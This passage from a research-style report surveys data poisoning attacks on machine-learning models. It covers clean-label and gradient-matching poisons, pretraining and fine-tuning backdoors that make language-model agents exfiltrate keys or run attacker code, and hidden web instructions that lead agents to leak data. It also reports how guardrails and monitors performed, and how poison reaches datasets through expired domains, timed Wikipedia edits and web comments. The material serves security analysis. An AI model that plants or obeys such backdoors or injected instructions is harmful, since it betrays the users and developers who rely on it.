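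The attack was tested on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the example runs, the error rate was 2–5% when the added image had only a flipped label. It rose to 15–20% after the gradient steps altered that one image. A 7 labelled as a 1 had partly straightened into a 1.

The training set was so small that one image was about 1% of it. Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew all the training data. They accept that this is generally unrealistic, though an attacker could use similar data instead. Their method still matters for lenders and others who use simple models. Geiping and colleagues note that attackers can solve the bilevel problem directly for logistic regression and SVMs, but must use approximations for deep networks.

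### Feature collision and clean-label poisons

A reviewer who checks labels could catch a flipped one. In a clean-label attack, the attacker avoids this by making small changes to the content of a genuine, correctly labelled example, so the label still looks correct to the reviewer.

Shafahi and colleagues introduced a clean-label attack called feature collision. It exploits transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network that somebody else has trained, keeps most of its layers fixed and trains only the last layer on new images. The fixed layers turn an image x into a list of numbers, its features f(x), and the last layer draws a boundary between classes among those features. The attacker chooses a target image t, say a fish that the model should call a dog, and a base image b of a dog. The poison is the image x that minimises

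‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term brings the poison's features close to those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance. A reviewer labels the poison a dog, but in the network's feature space it lies beside the fish. Training moves the decision boundary to put the poison on the dog side, which puts the unaltered fish on that side too.

Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one poisoned image, and it always succeeded. Test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2%. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the fixed layers exactly. The last layer also had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

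A single poisoned image failed when the developer retrained all the layers, because the early layers learned to tell it from the target. To prevent this, the researchers used 50 poisoned images made from different base images and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. The attack succeeded in about 60% of trials when the target was a bird and the bases were dogs.

Feature collision also depends on which network the developer uses, because two networks can compute quite different features for the same picture. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) therefore crafts poisons against several networks at once. In its convex polytope attack, the target's features only have to be a weighted average of the poisons' features, so no single poison has to match the target exactly. Bullseye polytope is a later attack in the same family.

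### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues designed gradient matching for networks trained from scratch. The attacker alters correctly labelled images so that training on them pushes the model's weights in the same direction as training on a mislabelled copy of the target would. Using the mislabelled copy itself would teach the model the wrong answer directly, but a reviewer might notice it.

The attacker needs one clean, trained network. Let gₜ be the gradient of its loss with respect to its weights on the target image, computed with the wrong label. The attacker then takes training images that truly belong to the wrong class and calls the sum of their gradients gₚ. The attack minimises

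B = 1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖)

B is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues took 250 small steps to lower B, moving the images back inside the perturbation budget after each one, as in PGD. They repeated this from eight random starting points and kept the best set of poisons.

In the earlier two-input loan model, for example, the target is the same applicant, who has an income of 0.3 and credit use of 0.8 and will default. If labelled "repaid", this applicant would produce a gradient of (−0.18, −0.48) on the two weights. A borrower who really did repay, with an income of 0.6 and credit use of 0.2, produces (−0.07, −0.02), and B is 0.37. If the attacker changes that borrower's income to 0.5 and credit use to 0.3, the gradient becomes (−0.09, −0.05) and B falls to 0.22. The label is still true, but training on the record now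 raises the credit-use weight more than twice as much, which helps the target.

Geiping and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular suitcase. The altered training images look normal and the scanner performs well in validation, so there is no sign of a problem until the suitcase is scanned.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the researchers altered 1% of the training images by up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Newly trained networks gave the target image the attacker's label 90% of the time. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images altered by up to 8 on the same scale. Making the altered images took less than four hours on a graphics processor.

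Developers often crop, shift and flip images at random during training so that a model copes with variation. In one comparison, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate rose back to 91% when the researchers simulated the same random changes while crafting the poisons.

The researchers also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to a Google service that trains models without revealing their design. The trained model gave the target image the attacker's label in one of five runs. They tried only one target, so the result shows that the attack can work on an unknown system, but not how often it does.

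### Training data crafted with PGD

PGD can also produce poisoned training data. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, trained a network on clean images, then ran 250 steps of PGD against it on every training image, changing each pixel by at most 8. They kept the original labels, so the poisons were clean-label. They then trained new networks on the poisons, which they had crafted without using any knowledge of those networks.

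On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of one standard network fell from 94.6% to 6.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.5%, so the damage came from the direction of the changes. On ImageNet, a version of the attack that pushed each class towards one chosen wrong class cut accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%.

Fowl and colleagues explain the effect as a form of hidden mislabelling. When PGD makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat, it adds faint patterns that the network associates with cats. The picture keeps the label "dog", so a new network trained on it learns to associate cat patterns with dogs, and later classifies real cats as dogs. To support this explanation, the researchers relabelled each poisoned image with the class that the first network assigned to it after the attack. Training on those labels brought accuracy back up to 75.7%.

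The attack requires control of almost all the training data. With 20% of the images left clean, accuracy was 88.2%, about the same as when the model was trained on those clean images alone. With 80% clean, it was 93.7%, less than a percentage point below normal. An attacker who can insert only a small share of the records would therefore achieve little.

The method suits a party that controls everything it releases. Fowl and colleagues have in mind social media companies that want to make their users' photographs useless to anyone who scrapes them. The method can also work when only part of a dataset is altered, if that part covers whole categories. In a face recognition test, they altered only the images of certain people, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. Adversarial training, in which the developer alters the images again during training, restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83.0%.

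### How far success depends on the test conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that published success rates often relied on unusual test conditions. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in roughly its original setting, but only 51% of the time with a more common training algorithm and random changes to the images. When the developer used a different network from the attacker's, success was below 20%. Flipping the target image left to right reduced it to 7%, a serious weakness for an attacker trying to hide a physical object from a camera.

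Some poisoned images were also more visibly altered than their designers had suggested. One feature collision poison, made from a picture of a cat, was unrecognisable. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore set a standard benchmark in which the attacker controls 1% of the training images and can change each pixel value by at most 8. The table gives success rates for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

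| Attack | Last layer retrained, network known | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

Bullseye polytope lost nine-tenths of its success when the attacker did not know the network. Against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, only gradient matching succeeded more than 3% of the time. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32%. Gradient matching also became less effective as the target network differed more from the one used to craft the poisons. When Geiping and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 benchmark with poisons crafted on one network, the attack succeeded 45% of the time against that type of network, 36%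 against a similar one and 8% against a less similar one. Crafting the poisons on a mixture of all three types raised the lowest figure to 35%. An attacker who can guess the likely architectures therefore does not need to know which one the developer chose.

The share of poisoned data alone is a poor measure of danger. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% while changing the size of the training set, and attack success rates varied with no consistent trend. A claim that a model tolerates 1% poisoned data may not hold after the provider collects more data.

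### The position in 2026

Researchers still use these attacks from 2018 to 2020 as reference points. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean training data, uses feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching as its representative clean-label attacks.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, updated in September 2026. They used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, poisoning 1% of the training data to try to make the model classify each picture as each of the other classes in turn. The average success rate was 78.9%, but results varied widely. The attack succeeded in all eight trials in 59% of cases, and in less than 40% of trials in 17% of cases.

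They could partly predict which target pictures would be harder to attack. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each picture was classified correctly throughout training. Among pictures of planes, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time on those classified most consistently and 93.8% of the time on those classified least consistently. The finished model's confidence was not a useful guide, because some pictures it classified with almost complete confidence were easy to attack as a result of inconsistent classification earlier in training. The prediction also failed on TinyImageNet, possibly because the networks had too few examples of each class to learn them well.

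Adding more poisoned data did not make up for a difficult target. On a sample of the most consistently classified pictures, raising the poisoned share of the training data from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success rate only from 64% to 73%. On the least consistently classified pictures, poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for a 70% success rate. This suggests that loan applicants near the threshold are the easiest to help or harm, as in the worked example, although Xu and colleagues tested only images.

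Xu and colleagues' average is far above the 26% in the earlier benchmark, but the two figures are for different kinds of attacker. To measure the worst case, Xu and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the training data and the architecture. They cite the earlier benchmark as evidence that attacks succeed far less often without this knowledge. They also let the attacker replace existing images with altered ones. This is easier than poisoning a model only by adding new records, which is all many outsiders could do.

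Evidence on the optimised attacks comes mostly from images, while many high-risk systems use tables of personal data. Fields that accept only listed categories, such as a loan's purpose, hinder both gradient-based poisoning and PGD. Jagielski and colleagues restricted their gradient-based attacks to images for this reason and used label flipping on the census records. For a credit or recruitment system, the threat from false labels concentrated on one group is therefore better supported by evidence than the threat from records optimised using gradients.

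## Backdoors and how few poisoned examples they need

Unlike a targeted poisoning attack, a backdoor works on any input that contains the trigger, so the attacker can decide later when to use it. The model has to behave normally on other inputs, because a drop in ordinary accuracy could lead the developer to investigate.

### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose the lender's two-input loan model gains a third input, t, which is 1 if the applicant's description of the loan contains a certain odd phrase and 0 otherwise. No genuine borrower has ever used the phrase. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight on t is (p − y)t, which is zero for every genuine record, so training on genuine records never changes that weight.

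An attacker now copies the record of the applicant who will default, adds the phrase and labels the record "repaid". The gradient on the new weight is 0.40 − 1 = −0.60, so training raises the weight. If enough such records raise it from 0 to 2, the phrase increases this applicant's estimated probability of repayment from 0.40 to 0.83, and the lender approves the loan. The poisoned records also change the weights for income and credit use, but thousands of genuine records counteract those changes. For an application without the phrase, t is 0, so the new weight has no effect.

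In this model, extra genuine records do not weaken the backdoor, because they do not change the weight on t. A large neural network, however, uses the same weights for the trigger and for ordinary inputs, so clean data can weaken a backdoor by an amount that has to be measured by experiment.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers measure accuracy on test data, so a backdoor cannot affect the score if no test record contains the trigger. Poisoned examples that entered the data before the developer split it into training and test sets do not lower the score either.

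Researchers who plant a backdoor know the trigger, so they can report the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger, the clean accuracy on inputs without it, and sometimes the near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model correctly ignores a similar but different pattern. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which the backdoor may not change at all. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models with and without poisoned text. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

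Security scanners do not help much either. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that scanners for downloaded models look for malicious code that runs when the file loads, but a backdoor in the parameters is not code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned.

### The 72-model experiment

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text, mostly from the public web. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so on that assumption larger models are harder to poison. At 0.1%, an attacker would need to plant 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on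 260 billion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents, rather than a fixed share of the training data, would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

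The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. To detect this, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Here pᵢ is the probability a language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has a very high perplexity because each token is unlikely given the ones before it. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text had noticeably degraded.

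The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

The experiment tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so it gives only a rough estimate of how many a backdoor needs. The same pattern of successes and failures would have appeared if that threshold had risen from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. The training records give finer evidence, since in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor took hold after the model had seen a similar number of them at every model size. The experiment therefore supports the title's "near-constant"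 better than "constant".

### Number or percentage

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computation, they continued pretraining a public 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the percentage. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same training step. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

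The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The data taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests that had no trigger or only a similar-looking phrase. An attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service gave the same result, so the finding is not limited to one model family.

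*SilentCall* (2026) is the closest to an independent replication. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to a software tool. A run counted as successful if the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. Success was predicted by the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage, but the number needed was higher than in the gibberish experiment. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Close to that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs test the claim more narrowly than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, where it varied a hundredfold.

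A provider that wants to limit poisoning should therefore track the number of unverified records as well as their percentage. A 0.1% cap on unverified data allows 100 such records in a dataset of 100,000 and a million in a dataset of a billion.

### Subtler aims and larger models

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and an attacker gains little from it beyond disruption. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach data theft to a leading model, which is much larger than any in the experiment. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

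Later experiments suggest that it often does. Complex triggers are also harder to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tests triggers made of several strings that must all appear in the input. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings most failed.

Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence on harmful behaviour planted in pretraining. They tried to make a command-line AI agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, then put each model through the usual later stages of training on clean data. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt ran the command. With an ordinary file path as the trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest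 model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were only 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

Those runs used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single run with the weaker, rare-string trigger, and they did not repeat the test with the file path. At the full dose, an alternative design of the poisoned text reached only 3.2% with the file path, compared with 92.7% for the original design. A low success rate in one experiment may therefore only mean that the attack was poorly designed.

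The larger of these models were more vulnerable, but all three were trained on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more. Souly and colleagues did increase the text with model size, and found that the number of poisoned examples needed stayed roughly constant. Neither experiment tested models with more than 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to test this.

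### Survival through later training

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences between answers. They often also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Each stage changes the model's parameters and could erase a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues tested only part of this. They took models that switched language almost every time they saw the trigger and continued pretraining them on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. With only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest. They did not put their pretrained models through realistic later training, so their results don't show whether the 250-document backdoor would survive it.

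In Hu and colleagues' experiment, later training did little to remove the backdoor. The largest model's success rate with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate had been low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives its instructions. The backdoor began to work once clean fine-tuning taught the model that format, so a test of the pretrained model alone could have missed the backdoor even with the right trigger.

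### Backdoors inherited from a downloaded model

Most companies do not pretrain their own language models. A recruitment firm might download one and fine-tune it on its own records to rank job applications. If the downloaded model has a backdoor, which is a case of model poisoning under the AI Act, an applicant who knows the trigger could put it in a CV. The model's supplier controls every stage of its earlier training, so it can use far more poisoned data than an outsider could slip into a dataset.

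This control can also make a backdoor harder to notice. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that poisoned fine-tuning alone could not give a coding agent a reliable backdoor without harming its ordinary work. The researchers added a reinforcement learning stage to restore the lost performance.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how much of an inherited backdoor survives further training. They gave three coding models a backdoor that made the agent send out stored passwords and keys when a file contained a trigger. Training the models on clean examples then cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion model and 7% for the 30-billion model. Reinforcement learning left those rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

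Clean fine-tuning therefore helped a lot, but an attacker can prepare for it. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model extra training to make its backdoor last, 74% of attacks still worked after clean fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The backdoored 30-billion-parameter model, however, was poorly disguised. It solved 6.7% of a set of software problems, down from 33.7% before the researchers planted the backdoor, and any developer who checked its advertised performance would notice the loss.

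### Malice in Agentland

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to plant a backdoor in an AI agent: poisoning its fine-tuning data, supplying a model that already has a backdoor, and tampering with the websites or tools from which a developer collects training examples. They tested web-browsing agents and agents that use customer-service tools for a shop or an airline. In each case, the backdoor made the agent send the attacker private user information or details of the user's task.

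When they poisoned the data directly, the shop agent's backdoor had a sharp threshold. It never worked with 40 poisoned examples and worked 1% of the time with 80, but with 100 examples, 2.5% of the data, it worked 97% of the time. The web agent's backdoor needed at least 225 examples to work at all, and with 454 it worked 99% of the time. These thresholds are well below the 750 in *SilentCall*, so a provider cannot treat any single number of poisoned records as safe. The poisoned agents completed as many ordinary tasks as clean ones. Larger models gave no protection. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

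To test the inherited backdoor, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean examples. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time on the customer-service tasks and every time on the web tasks. For the web agent, the clean data came from the same source as the original poisoned data. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors survived much less often, but they judged a single response to each trigger, whereas Boisvert and colleagues gave the agent a whole task in which to misbehave. The two studies also used different tasks and amounts of poison. A developer cannot assume from either result that a given amount of clean fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

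An attacker can poison training data by tampering with websites and tools, without access to the dataset or the model. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks, then train a cheaper agent on the records. In one experiment, hidden instructions on a web page or in a tool's output led the teacher to leak data, and these leaks entered the training examples. Fine-tuning raised the share of tasks in which the cheaper agent obeyed the same hidden instructions from 17% to 100% for customer-service tasks and from 41% to 92% for web tasks.

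The table shows how the defences performed. The first four, all guardrail models, screened the directly poisoned training data. The others were meant to detect the backdoor in operation. Watch the Weights flags inputs that strongly activate whatever fine-tuning changed in the model, and the three GPT-5 models judged whether the agent's actions looked malicious.

| Defence | Web: attacks caught | Web: false alarms | Customer service: attacks caught | Customer service: false alarms |
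|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |
| Watch the Weights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

Watch the Weights caught every attack only because it flagged nearly everything. It sets its limits using examples of normal use, and the available examples did not resemble the agent's real tasks closely enough. As a judge, GPT-5 mini was perfect on the web tasks but useless on customer service, where agents routinely handle addresses and card numbers and sending data to another system can be legitimate. A judge needs the user's request to distinguish a legitimate transfer from a malicious one.

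One guardrail, AprielGuard, did better on the data from tampered websites, catching 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned examples with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues point out that more than 370 would remain, above the 225 at which the web attack began to work. The attack became reliable at 454, so screening of this quality might weaken an attack without stopping it.

### Microsoft's research of November 2026

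In *Trained to betray* (2026), published by Microsoft, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Hu and colleagues studied the same kind of harm, but here the poison enters after pretraining, through the files that developers download to adapt a model.

The other attack needs no poisoned examples. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), an attacker can add a backdoor to a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. A provider could verify every training record and still deploy a model with this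 backdoor if someone edited the model file afterwards.

Such edits do leave evidence in the parameters, and Microsoft found that leading AI agents can identify them as anomalies. According to Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, the company had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

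## How poisoned data gets in, and whether attacks are increasing

Researchers who test poisoning usually add the poisoned data to the training set themselves, but a real attacker needs a way to get it in. The access required depends on where the developer's data comes from. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider could poison large collections of images and text from the web.

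### Expired domains and timed edits

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label. Developers download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different images. The attacker must buy the domain but does not need access to the dataset or the developer's computers. The attacker cannot change the captions or labels, because they are part of the list.

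In 2023, controlling 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets studied cost less than $60 a year. The table gives figures for five of them.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face (faces) | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
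| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. The three oldest are collections of faces, the kind of data biometric systems learn from. New datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

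The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset to find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. A model trained on that copy gave a chosen image the label the attacker wanted in 60% of trials.

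Their other attack uses Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots, which Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. A false edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. Across 35 other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. These estimates ignore account bans and limits on rapid editing, so a real attacker would manage less.

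The researchers then looked for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain attack. They searched one dataset for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found one case, which served advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. Apparently nobody had used the attack, although it had been cheap and available for years.

### Changes since 2023

Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which let a developer check whether an image has changed since the maintainer hashed it. Three large collections published after the paper first appeared still had none.

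A hash cannot help if the page was already poisoned when the maintainer first copied it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied one way to put poison there, which is to post comments on other people's websites. The attacker needs only software that fills in comment forms. In Dolma 3, an open training dataset, 97% of the documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and only 0.067% come from Wikipedia.

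Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a poisoned comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, the number that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. By the same figures, an attacker who chose only pages with comments would need about 6,300 posts, if every site accepted them. Advertisements were useless for poisoning because their content does not appear in the text crawlers extract.

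The researchers posted comments only on their own test sites, which ran WordPress with default settings. Real sites may block automated posts, and other developers may filter their data differently, so the true chance of inclusion could be lower.

To measure the effect of such comments, they also pretrained language models on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.001% of the training text poisoned, the largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's company 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on examples of good answers, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models than in smaller ones. This result is much weaker than the backdoors that survived later training, although a small shift in a model with many users could still be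 useful to an advertiser or a government.

### Suppliers of data, labels and models

Web comments can reach a credit-scoring model only if its provider builds it on a language model trained on web text. Poisoned data is more likely to reach a credit-scoring model through a supplier.

Public repositories let account holders upload datasets and trained models. An attacker must either persuade developers to use a poisoned upload or take over the account of a publisher those developers already trust. To poison data that a company sells, an attacker needs a job at that company, access to its systems, or a way to feed false records to its sources. One vendor may supply many lenders, so a single alteration could affect all of them.

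Workers at a labelling contractor have less access, since they can usually change only labels. But they see each record before labelling it, so they can target one group of people, as Jagielski and colleagues did in their attack on census records.

Downloaded models can also carry ordinary malware, which people often confuse with poisoning. Some model file formats can include code that runs when a developer opens the file. This code can steal passwords without changing the model's parameters. A scanner may find such code, unlike a backdoor in the parameters, so a count of malicious files on a model repository could include no poisoned models.

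An intruder can poison a model by using malware to change its training records. To confirm such an attack, an investigator has to find the altered data or parameters and link them to a change in the model's behavior.

### User feedback and federated learning

Some systems keep learning from their users, so an attacker needs only one or more ordinary accounts to poison them. The classic case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down in 2016 after 16 hours online because exchanges with hostile users had led it to post offensive messages (*Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025).

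The effort this route takes depends on what counts as feedback. Marking an email as "not spam" takes a second, but an applicant who wanted to add a false example of a repaid loan to a lender's records would have to misstate some facts, obtain the loan and repay it over three to five years. Few attackers would do this many times, so insiders who can edit outcomes directly are a greater concern for lenders.

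In federated learning, an attacker needs to control only one participant, and the central server never receives the records behind that participant's updates. Suppose ten hospitals train a scan-reading model together and the server averages their updates. An attacker at one hospital who wants to raise a weight by 0.3 can send an update of 3.0, since averaging divides it by ten. If the server limits the size of updates, the attacker must spread the change over many rounds of training.

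### Document stores and agent memory

Many language-model systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a store of documents for the passages most relevant to a question and add them to the model's input before it answers. To manipulate an answer, an attacker must write a passage that ranks highly in the search for that question and leads the model to the wrong conclusion. The attacker also needs permission to add a document to the store, or control of a website that the system searches.

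For example, a lender's AI assistant might look up lending rules in a shared folder. If an employee adds a false note saying that self-employed applicants need no proof of income, the note could affect all their applications until someone deletes it. Deleting it restores the system immediately because the model's parameters have not changed. Strictly, this is manipulation of input data, not data poisoning, though security specialists often call both "poisoning".

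Agent memory can be poisoned in a similar way. Some AI agents save notes from one task to use in later ones. An attacker only needs to get the agent to read a web page or email containing text that induces it to save a false fact or an instruction. The agent may then act on it weeks later, during a different request. By then the harmful input may be gone, which makes the cause hard to trace. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, November 2026) reported that researchers were warning about such attacks.

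Stored text can also become training data. If a developer later fine-tunes a model on an agent's records, a false note that was easy to delete ends up in the model's parameters. This happened in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment with tampered websites.

### Campaigns to influence chatbots

The best-documented campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on how one group of developers filters Russian state propaganda out of its training data. The Decoder reported that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so human readers are probably not its main audience.

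NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. This result does not show that the stories had entered anyone's training data. NewsGuard described the network's target as the data that chatbots retrieve, in a passage quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

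A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt four times in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, nearly all of them replies to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that the cause was a lack of good sources, not manipulation.

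The data don't fully support that conclusion. A campaign that publishes millions of articles will have most influence on topics where little else exists, so the same result would appear if the manipulation worked only on those topics. The study does show that the effect on ordinary questions was small, but it was a small test of models from early 2025. In July 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that researchers had found chatbots still citing such material.

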